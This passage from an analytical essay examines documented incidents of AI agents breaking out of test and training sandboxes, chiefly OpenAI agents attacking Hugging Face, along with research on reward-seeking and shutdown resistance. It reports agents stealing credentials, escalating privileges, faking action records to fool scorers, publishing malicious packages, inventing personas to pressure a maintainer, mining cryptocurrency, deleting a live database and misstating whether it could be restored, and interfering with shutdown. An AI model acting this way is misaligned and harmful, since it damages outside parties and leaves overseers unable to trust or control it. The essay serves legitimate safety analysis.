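Some of that gap arises because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, whereas a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to find the board. Even so, a 47-fold difference is strong evidence that being blocked mattered, and it agrees with the higher cheating rates Phan and colleagues measured on tasks with no honest solution.

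The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than the 198 that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have obtained correct flags for about 70 tasks by forbidden routes. The second is quite possible, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their flags.

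In May, two blocked tasks that had nothing to do with hacking led agents to misuse the package service. One was a spreadsheet task and the other needed a biology file. ExploitGym, a test full of hacking exercises, presumably made matters worse by combining skilled models, no filters and a habit of looking for flaws, but removing it would not have removed the problem. OpenAI concedes that faults in its infrastructure and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Blocked tasks are evidently a regular part of training, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare combination of events.

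Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the message board. This does not show that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules, because more steps also give it more chances to try the package service. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be very persistent, which is useful in honest work. But on an impossible task, an agent that rarely gives up will run out of permitted things to try and go on to forbidden ones.

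### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used AI models to search the reasoning records and actions from millions of past training and test runs. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond their limits.

In one case, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine, and the task required the post's "updated" time to read exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had more privileges than it should have. It used the browser to give itself full administrator access to the machine, then changed the time. The timestamp matched the requirement, so the scorer gave a positive reward.

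Nobody had told the agent to take those powers, and probably nobody had told it not to. The events show a required value and an obstacle, but it is hard to find any wish for freedom in them. The whole chain of actions earned a reward in training, which made all of it more likely to happen again, including the search for powers the agent had not been given.

Another agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the library into its answer and received the reward.

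OpenAI reports that cheating of this general kind became more common during the training runs behind the incident. Most of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. Agents also probed off-limits infrastructure more often over part of one run that contributed to the internal model.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level in one training run, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training that rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool. When the tool was switched off, some agents cooperated through improvised channels instead. Agents would leave notes in shared systems, often only as reminders to themselves, and others that found the notes would infer that other agents were present.

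These findings fit the earlier account of how a habit of crossing spreads. They come from a real training run, which makes them more valuable than results from a toy model, but they are not a controlled experiment. OpenAI has not reported retraining the same model without the faulty rewards, or said how often probing succeeded compared with honest work, and that difference would drive the spread. A model that becomes more skilled during training will also find more openings to probe, so some of the rise could reflect ability. The people who searched for misconduct also had the incident already in mind, and they looked largely at what the models had written down.

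### OpenAI's test of its production setup

The agents in the incident ran with short, generic instructions. OpenAI's products run the model in a different harness and add a longer system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, which encourages the model to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. The production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

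OpenAI's finding is encouraging and not very surprising, given how much reminders and harnesses mattered in CheatBench. It extends that pattern from petty cheating to attacks on infrastructure, and suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how people set the model up.

But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report omits the starting rate, the number of runs and the name of the model tested. The phrase "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average. OpenAI credits the harness of ChatGPT, its chatbot, in one passage and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Since the harness and the prompt changed together, the result does not show which of them caused the drop.

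A 100-fold reduction also offers less protection when there are tens of thousands of agents. It would leave about 12 agents on the message board and 7 in the attack if it applied evenly to the July figures. The real benefit could be larger, because 12 agents have less to share than 1,200 and may never find one another. It could also be smaller, because a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems.

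OpenAI does not say whether the evaluation included the unusual conditions of the July incident, in which runs lasted days and agents had a board full of messages from other agents urging them on. An instruction that works in the first hour may become less effective after a thousand failed attempts. Developers who want to know a model's full abilities will also sometimes have reason to leave such instructions out, as OpenAI did, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

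Products have other protections. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission before they go ahead. When OpenAI ran this model over records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was given. Some would still have got through, and the agents never faced a reviewer that was blocking their actions.

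### How far to trust the two reports

OpenAI investigated its own failure, and its account of the training is the only one. The remit of Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the rise in probing, the timestamp case and the 100-fold reduction. Only the reduction reflects well on the company, which is a reason to treat that claim with somewhat more caution.

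OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the independent report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues say they marked any omission important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, although their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions.

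The investigators' first 285 or so transcripts, the step-by-step records of single runs, turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. This is good evidence that few participants are missing, at least on the main board between 7 and 13 July.

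Reading all the transcripts was a larger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled them on purpose.

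The agents had also altered some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked command results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a convincing fake would be hard to find.

Counts of messages and agents are probably reliable despite these problems, because simple searches can check them. Judgements about why agents acted are less reliable. The two reports differ even on the purpose of the attack, which OpenAI describes as a search for solutions and Wijk and colleagues describe as mainly a search for clues about the scorer. They also differ on smaller matters, such as the working credentials in the dataset, of which OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues mention two.

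Neither report prints the full instructions that the agents received. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main complaint about OpenAI's account is that it omits the prompt. The omission matters more because OpenAI itself found that a different prompt and harness can greatly change the behaviour.

Siddik's review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), written in July before either report, lists several mechanisms that researchers have proposed for such behaviour, including gaming a badly specified goal, carrying a learned goal into new situations where it does not fit, and seeking power as a means to other ends. Siddik cautions that this literature does not establish that any one of them produced the incident.

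The August reports supply many of the facts that Siddik lacked, and they make some explanations much more likely than others. Evidence supports blocked tasks, long runs, rewarded probing and messages from other agents as explanations. But in July all of these were present at once, along with a package service that had unknown flaws, and nobody has reported rerunning the test with one of these factors removed. That would now be difficult with the model that mattered most, because OpenAI has shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

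## What the agents' reasoning shows about wanting

Without a rerun, much of the evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face is in their written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues had in raw form. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. That may well be right, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, so readers have to check the claim against the independent report.

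### Why agents joined the attack

More agents joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July than in any other hour. Wijk and colleagues took 100 of the agents that joined then and had AI models tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
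| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. The AI models classified understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30%.

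None of the seven reasons is about freedom, survival or being outside the sandbox. The interest in infrastructure and credentials comes closest, since these are useful for almost any purpose. Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted roughly this interest, and an agent can have it without valuing being outside the sandbox.

Many of the agents were less purposeful than the table suggests. Often they had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new even if all those agents had failed.

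The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the AI models' tags carefully. All 100 agents had access to the same message board, so a few influential messages may account for much of the agreement. But the count was 97 out of 100, so the overall pattern would hold even if many tags were wrong, and it fits what the agents did.

### The check that did not exist

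The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. This belief is the most revealing thing about them because it helps distinguish between explanations that would otherwise predict much the same behaviour.

The agents spent days looking for a way to satisfy or deceive a check that they wrongly believed was part of the test. An agent with a habit of submitting any correct answer it found would have submitted the flag and passed. Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, as when an agent copied a hidden software library into its answer. An agent that mainly wanted to be outside would have had little use for the scorer's source code.

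The agents even avoided correct answers. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned", because it expected to be disqualified when the scorer found the flag in its record. Some agents warned newcomers not to look. Their belief about the scorer makes sense of this behaviour, which is otherwise hard to explain.

The same belief affected individual decisions. One agent that was about to submit had prepared a way to tamper with the scoring. It dropped the plan after estimating that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, and noting that a strict judge would reject the result anyway.

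Another agent, one of the main coordinators on the board, sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs that the test told agents to attack. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Still, an agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to carry on.

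Cummins required that a system be able to use a belief as a premise and revise it on evidence. The agents constantly used their belief about the scorer as a premise. They had little chance to revise it, because submitting an answer ended the run. But they did revise other beliefs. At one point they thought memory shortages were causing their sandboxes to restart, and they gave up the idea when several agents reported restarts without a shortage.

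All this fits planning towards a represented outcome much better than it fits blind habit. The outcome was a pass from the scorer as the agents imagined it. Selection during training probably made them care about scorers in general, but their mistake about this one came from a paper they read during the test, so training cannot have supplied it.

Even if this is only a very general habit of working out what the scorer checks and then satisfying it, it is functional wanting in the sense used here. A system can follow such a habit only if it represents the scorer and lets that representation guide its actions. A better reason for caution is that Wijk and colleagues did not establish what the agents submitted. When their time was nearly up, some may have submitted the flag they had worked out.

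### Rules, other agents and people

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 records for any agent that had decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

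A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third found email credentials on a hijacked machine and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. Objecting to social engineering in the middle of a break-in is strange, but it shows that rules influenced these agents as well as the aim of passing the test. The rules were usually not enough to hold them back.

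Some agents also gave up their own chances for the sake of others. The board wanted to know what would happen if an agent took down the program it was supposed to attack, but an agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its task. One agent decided to do it after another told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". A different agent, which had a very large budget left, hesitated but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

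These cases fit badly with both a desire to survive and the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. The second explanation fits better than it first seems to, because many of the volunteers thought they were already poisoned and others had little budget left, so they believed they were giving up almost nothing. The agents that recruited them made this same argument.

Training is a simpler explanation than altruism for why the agents followed instructions from the board. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained in teamwork, which could explain this behaviour.

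The agents' reasoning hardly mentioned people. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six. None of these agents alerted anyone, and those that saw no way to do so did not look for one. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user."

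The agents rarely thought about hiding from people either. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose was always to fool the scorer. The agents also tried to get past automated security checks that blocked their next step. One would expect this of agents aiming for a passing verdict, since they did not think a human would give it.

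### The dispute over human-like description

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni supports Alan Woodward's view that the agent did what OpenAI asked. In a column for GeekWire, he calls this incident and others like it "the shortest path to a high score" and thinks they require only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard".

Both are right that none of this requires malice. But Marius Hobbhahn told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task, and the agents' reasoning supports this. Etzioni's phrase is also wrong about the July attack. The shortest path to a high score was to submit the flag. To explain why the agents took a much longer one, Etzioni would have to add what they believed about the scoreboard.

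This objection doesn't undermine his practical advice that developers should limit what an agent can access, whatever it wants or believes. A limit is weak if it depends on the agent having correct beliefs. He mentions a separate incident in which Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, and Claude believed this although the network was open.

In an article published by the Brussels university VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms objects to describing the agents in human terms. She was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called them three successive "AI civilisations". In her account, the agents learned by trial and error, under an inadequate system for scoring actions and detecting bad ones. She thinks stories of rebellious machines keep serious technical blunders from being scrutinised, and even win OpenAI admiration.

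The shared credentials and unsolvable tasks were blunders. Using words such as "sacrifice" and "altruism" also assumes things about inner life that nobody has tested.

Trial and error explains how the models came to have their dispositions, but not what those dispositions led to in a new situation. There is no sign that attacking Hugging Face raised any agent's score. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI's scorer worked, but refused to talk about the agents' beliefs, would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. In this case it seems more accurate to say that the agents believed something false than to avoid talking about belief.

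Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, thinks motives matter because they help predict what comes next. The July agents concentrated on fooling a program and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra worries that later agents with similar abilities could use them against human investigators. METR, where she works, wants inquiries into such incidents to focus on the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

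The predicted risk depends partly on the kind of motive an AI has. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares systems that pursue reward or something close to it with "classic schemers", which share one long-term goal and need control of the world's resources to achieve it. Reward-seekers are safer in many ways, partly because separate copies generally have no common goal and many of them would take little to satisfy. Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk.

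The July attack weakens the first of those reassurances. Hundreds of agents, each with its own task, took up a common project without needing a shared final goal, because they all expected to face the same scorer.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence of motive

The argument so far has mostly taken the agents' reasoning at face value. This is a weakness, because a model can leave things out of its reasoning or write down a reason that has little to do with its action.

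*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that reasoning about a grader, another name for a scorer, is some evidence of a motive, but calls it a poor way to measure one. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for two versions of OpenAI's o3 on tests designed to bring out this behaviour. The models wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of records but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of records they aimed their action at the grader without mentioning it.

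Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a detector reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This experiment comes close to the test that List's account of agency calls for.

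The July records of the agents' reasoning are probably better evidence than most. The agents went to great lengths to fake the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to disguise the reasoning and found none. They suspect this is because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, so the models may never have learned to take its readers into account. The agents also wrote down plenty that counted against them, so the reasoning does not look like it was written to impress a scorer.

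The agents' behaviour is also part of the evidence that they were planning. They built tools, ran experiments and risked their own tasks in ways that make sense if they believed in the check. If their stated reasons had no effect on what they did, it would be a remarkable coincidence that hundreds of agents spent days acting as though those reasons were true.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

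A stronger method is to change a model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this method to find that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Usually the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a model that serves the developer and a model that serves the grader behave the same way. The researchers had to make the grader and the developer disagree to tell these models apart. Simply telling the model about a disagreement works badly, because the model may not believe it or may guess that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

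To avoid this, the researchers used invented documents that never described an AI acting on anyone's preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader.

The opposing authority is essential because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style of code might adopt the style after inferring that users like it too. The researchers saw this happen in early trials without an opposing authority.

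In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

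The late version was honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and seldom otherwise. Simply valuing honesty would not explain this, because the model would then have kept its promise in both conditions. Nor would a fixed habit of finishing tasks, which would have led it to break the promise in both. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern. Neither version of o3 had received safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that OpenAI sold.

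Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though on three of four tests the user-pleasing model still slightly favoured the grader. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one style of code, that training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

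The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The researchers had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model may mean only that the method failed, so vigji's failure to find the effect in Olmo 3 is harder to interpret.

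The method also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding further modification. The reasoning records suggest that the July agents' behaviour depended on their beliefs about a scorer. The experiment supports this indirectly, by showing that training of this general kind can produce a model that behaves this way.

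### Models that interfered with shutdown

A similar dispute about motive began in 2025, when Palisade Research reported the results of a shutdown experiment. The researchers gave each model a series of simple problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. Some models, including o3, sometimes prevented the shutdown and kept working, even when instructed to allow it. This behaviour was easy to read as self-preservation.

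Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing, but not told which took priority. When the two researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. A model determined to survive should not have changed its behaviour so readily.

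Palisade followed this with a much larger study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Clearer and stronger instructions helped but did not solve the problem for every model. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions.

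Ambiguity therefore explains some of the behaviour but not all of it. Unfinished work could explain the rest, as could self-preservation. The title of the study's 2026 version, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gives unfinished work as the cause. A model that prioritises finishing its task will resist being switched off halfway, for the same reason that it might leave a sandbox. Self-preservation would be a better explanation if models still resisted once they had finished everything and had nothing to gain by continuing.

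The July agents provide a little evidence for the same side. Several agreed to experiments that could end their runs, and at least one run ended as a result. An agent that put its own continuation first would probably not have agreed. This does not settle the argument about o3, because the July agents were different models in a very different situation.

### A want to pass, not a want to escape

The records cannot show whether the agents felt anything, even when one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board. Containment may well have failed in July without felt wanting, and nothing in the attack requires it. But the evolved circuits are better evidence that containment can fail without it.

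The attack is a poor example of containment failing without functional wanting, because the agents' idea of a passing verdict guided what they did, even where that idea was wrong. The records fairly strongly support the narrower claim that agents can break out of containment without a functional want to escape. These agents broke out because they thought it would help them pass.

Researchers could test this directly by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation and convincing half of them that the scorer accepts any correct flag, however they obtained it. If the agents mainly want to pass, that half should submit the flag and stop. If many of them keep breaking into other systems after securing a pass, something besides the score is driving them.

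## What such failures look like in working infrastructure

Before OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had all disclosed that agents in their own hacking tests had acted against real systems. These agents got out in different ways, so anything the cases share is less likely to result from quirks of OpenAI's package service.

### Test agents that reached real systems

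Anthropic began looking for such cases two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs and found break-ins by three of its Claude models. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The prompt told the agent that it had no internet access but set no limit on where it could look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the network was in fact connected to the internet. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

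Meta's case looks similar. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems during a test Meta was running with Irregular. Reuters (2026) traced the open connection to a mistake by Irregular. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective.

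AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and the agent then tried to discredit Demir from another false account. The maintainer refused the code.

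| Agent | Limit it crossed | What left the way open | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated network | Configuration mistake | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic's second search, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Simulated network | Configuration mistake | Bulk download of a company's user data; deleted records | Anthropic's first search, in July |
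| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated network | Configuration mistake | Malicious package ran on 15 outside systems; entry to a security company's database | Anthropic's first search, in July |
| Anthropic research model | Simulated network | Configuration mistake | Break-in at a company's web application | Anthropic's first search, in July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Sandbox | Configuration mistake | Break-in at a company; changes to its internal systems | Meta promised a later account |
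| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Unwritten assumption about real targets | AISI's decision to allow internet access | Attempted attack on an open-source project; no known harm | Security alert about outgoing data |

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's were connected by accident, and AISI's were connected by design. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says.

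Martin is right about the differences, and nearly right about monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring did notice data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. But the agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitor that followed the test as it ran, and Anthropic also lists live monitoring among the measures that could have exposed its problem sooner. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The gaps in monitoring explain why these failures lasted, but not why the agents went out of bounds.

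Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases and worked on Meta's. Five of the six rows in the table may therefore come from the same kind of mistake, and they are weak evidence of how often sandboxes elsewhere are left open.

The rates are also hard to compare. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-bounds actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted every action beyond the scope of the test, including failed ones. Most of the 19 actions AISI found were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

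Nearly all of these cases again involve blocked work. Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their simulated targets before they turned to real ones, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI adds that this does not explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even though they had all they needed to solve the task as intended.

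### What the agents took to be real

Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, saying the false prompt had led the agents to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Oren Etzioni's example of an agent with a mistaken belief about its internet access comes from these cases. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote.

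Mythos 5, running as an agent, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, so that its simulated target would install it. It spent most of a run of almost 1,900 actions trying to get the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. This is a small example of Omohundro's convergent aim of acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any goal. PyPI removed the package within about an hour.

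Throughout the run, the agent called the internet around it a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed the outputs the agent had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The agent itself had reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment before the agent committed to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the agent acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but the agent still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

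At Hugging Face, the agents' beliefs about the scorer explained what they did. But here, Mythos 5's stated belief about the simulation seems to have made little difference to its actions, so the false prompt cannot fully explain them.

Another set of replays gives evidence on whether the agent was planning or carrying on out of habit. The researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing it read, the agent stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. Whether or not the agent cared about the rule, three more turns should not have changed how often it stopped. Anthropic calls this pattern a "momentum effect" and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. The replays began at points where the agent was already doing harm, which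 may exaggerate the effect. Still, a limit written at the start of a 10-to-34-hour run like these may have little force by the end.

The research model had looked more reassuring because it stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of that run, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

None of this suggests a desire to escape. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue.

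### Damage on AI training platforms

Agents in hacking tests are following instructions to break in, so these tests are a poor guide to what agents do when the work is harmless. Training platforms offer a broader sample. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a mishap that affects one sandbox in a million would happen about three times a day.

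Some of the damage came from agents looking for answers. They searched the platform's logs for solutions left behind and tried to forge requests from users. DeepSeek then restricted access to those files. While trying to get round the restriction, an agent corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. The agent looked for another route when the first was closed, as a planner should. It gained nothing from the shutdown, which was a side effect of pursuing the answer.

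Other damage came from ordinary commands. One agent ran a text search across its whole machine, which triggered a bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and crashed it. Another was meant to attack a separate virtual machine in a hacking exercise, but ran the attack inside its own container and crashed the kernel there. A third started a command that prints the same line endlessly, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of the output. Containers on a machine share its kernel, and a single DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 of them, so one agent's search can end the work of many others.

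These accidents are containment failures, and they support the claim that an agent with broad access and a task to finish can damage shared systems without aiming at anything outside its task. They aren't evidence that agents cross limits because doing so is rewarded, since a crashed kernel earns no reward.

Alibaba's ROME model fits the theory even less well. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised severe alerts about traffic from the servers training the model. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and when the researchers checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a network tunnel to an outside address. It had also diverted graphics processors from training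 to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the team's costs.

It matters whether these actions helped the agent's score. The researchers write that the tasks neither requested nor required them, yet also call them "instrumental side effects", which is odd because something instrumental serves an end. An unnecessary action can still help, and a tunnel might occasionally have given the agent a file it lacked. It is much harder to see how mining could improve a score on a programming task.

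The mining could be an example of Omohundro's convergent pursuit of resources, but the researchers report no plan for the money. It could equally be a habit picked up from training text or carried over from other tasks. Comparing the rewards in episodes with and without these actions would do much to settle which explanation is right. ROME is good evidence that containment can fail during training, but there is so far no evidence that it failed because leaving earned more reward.

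### Agents in ordinary use

The clearest everyday case involves a gym class. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell it from a report by ABC News in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list asked his personal agent, built with OpenClaw and running on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking service did not check who was cancelling a booking. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. He had not asked for that and immediately told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the cancelled place.

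In this case, crossing the limit did raise the score, because the user had asked to move up the list and each removal moved him up by one. The limit was an unwritten assumption about other people's bookings, and the gym's software did not enforce it. The user noticed the tiny effect immediately, which is unusual among these cases, but by then the agent could not reverse it.

The best-known earlier case had a bigger effect. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's public account, the agent told him that the data could not be restored, but it could be. The agent had working access to the live database, so the instruction to freeze changes was the only limit on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad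 Masad, apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones. Deleting the data did nothing for the application, so this looks like a blunder rather than a shortcut.

Of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, two from companies that remain anonymous, and 24 from public documents. METR believes most of those 24 describe real use. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR depends largely on what companies choose to publish, and says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

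Thirteen of the 44 come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the model. The card describes several incidents with early versions that Anthropic's staff were using. A researcher asked one version to end a particular evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. It ended all similar evaluations on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page while preparing it for a colleague. Others searched for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes got them. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to do their assigned tasks, by means nobody wanted.

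The server case deserves more attention than it gets, because nothing in it resembles an attack. The researcher wanted an evaluation to end, and it did, so the request itself was fulfilled.

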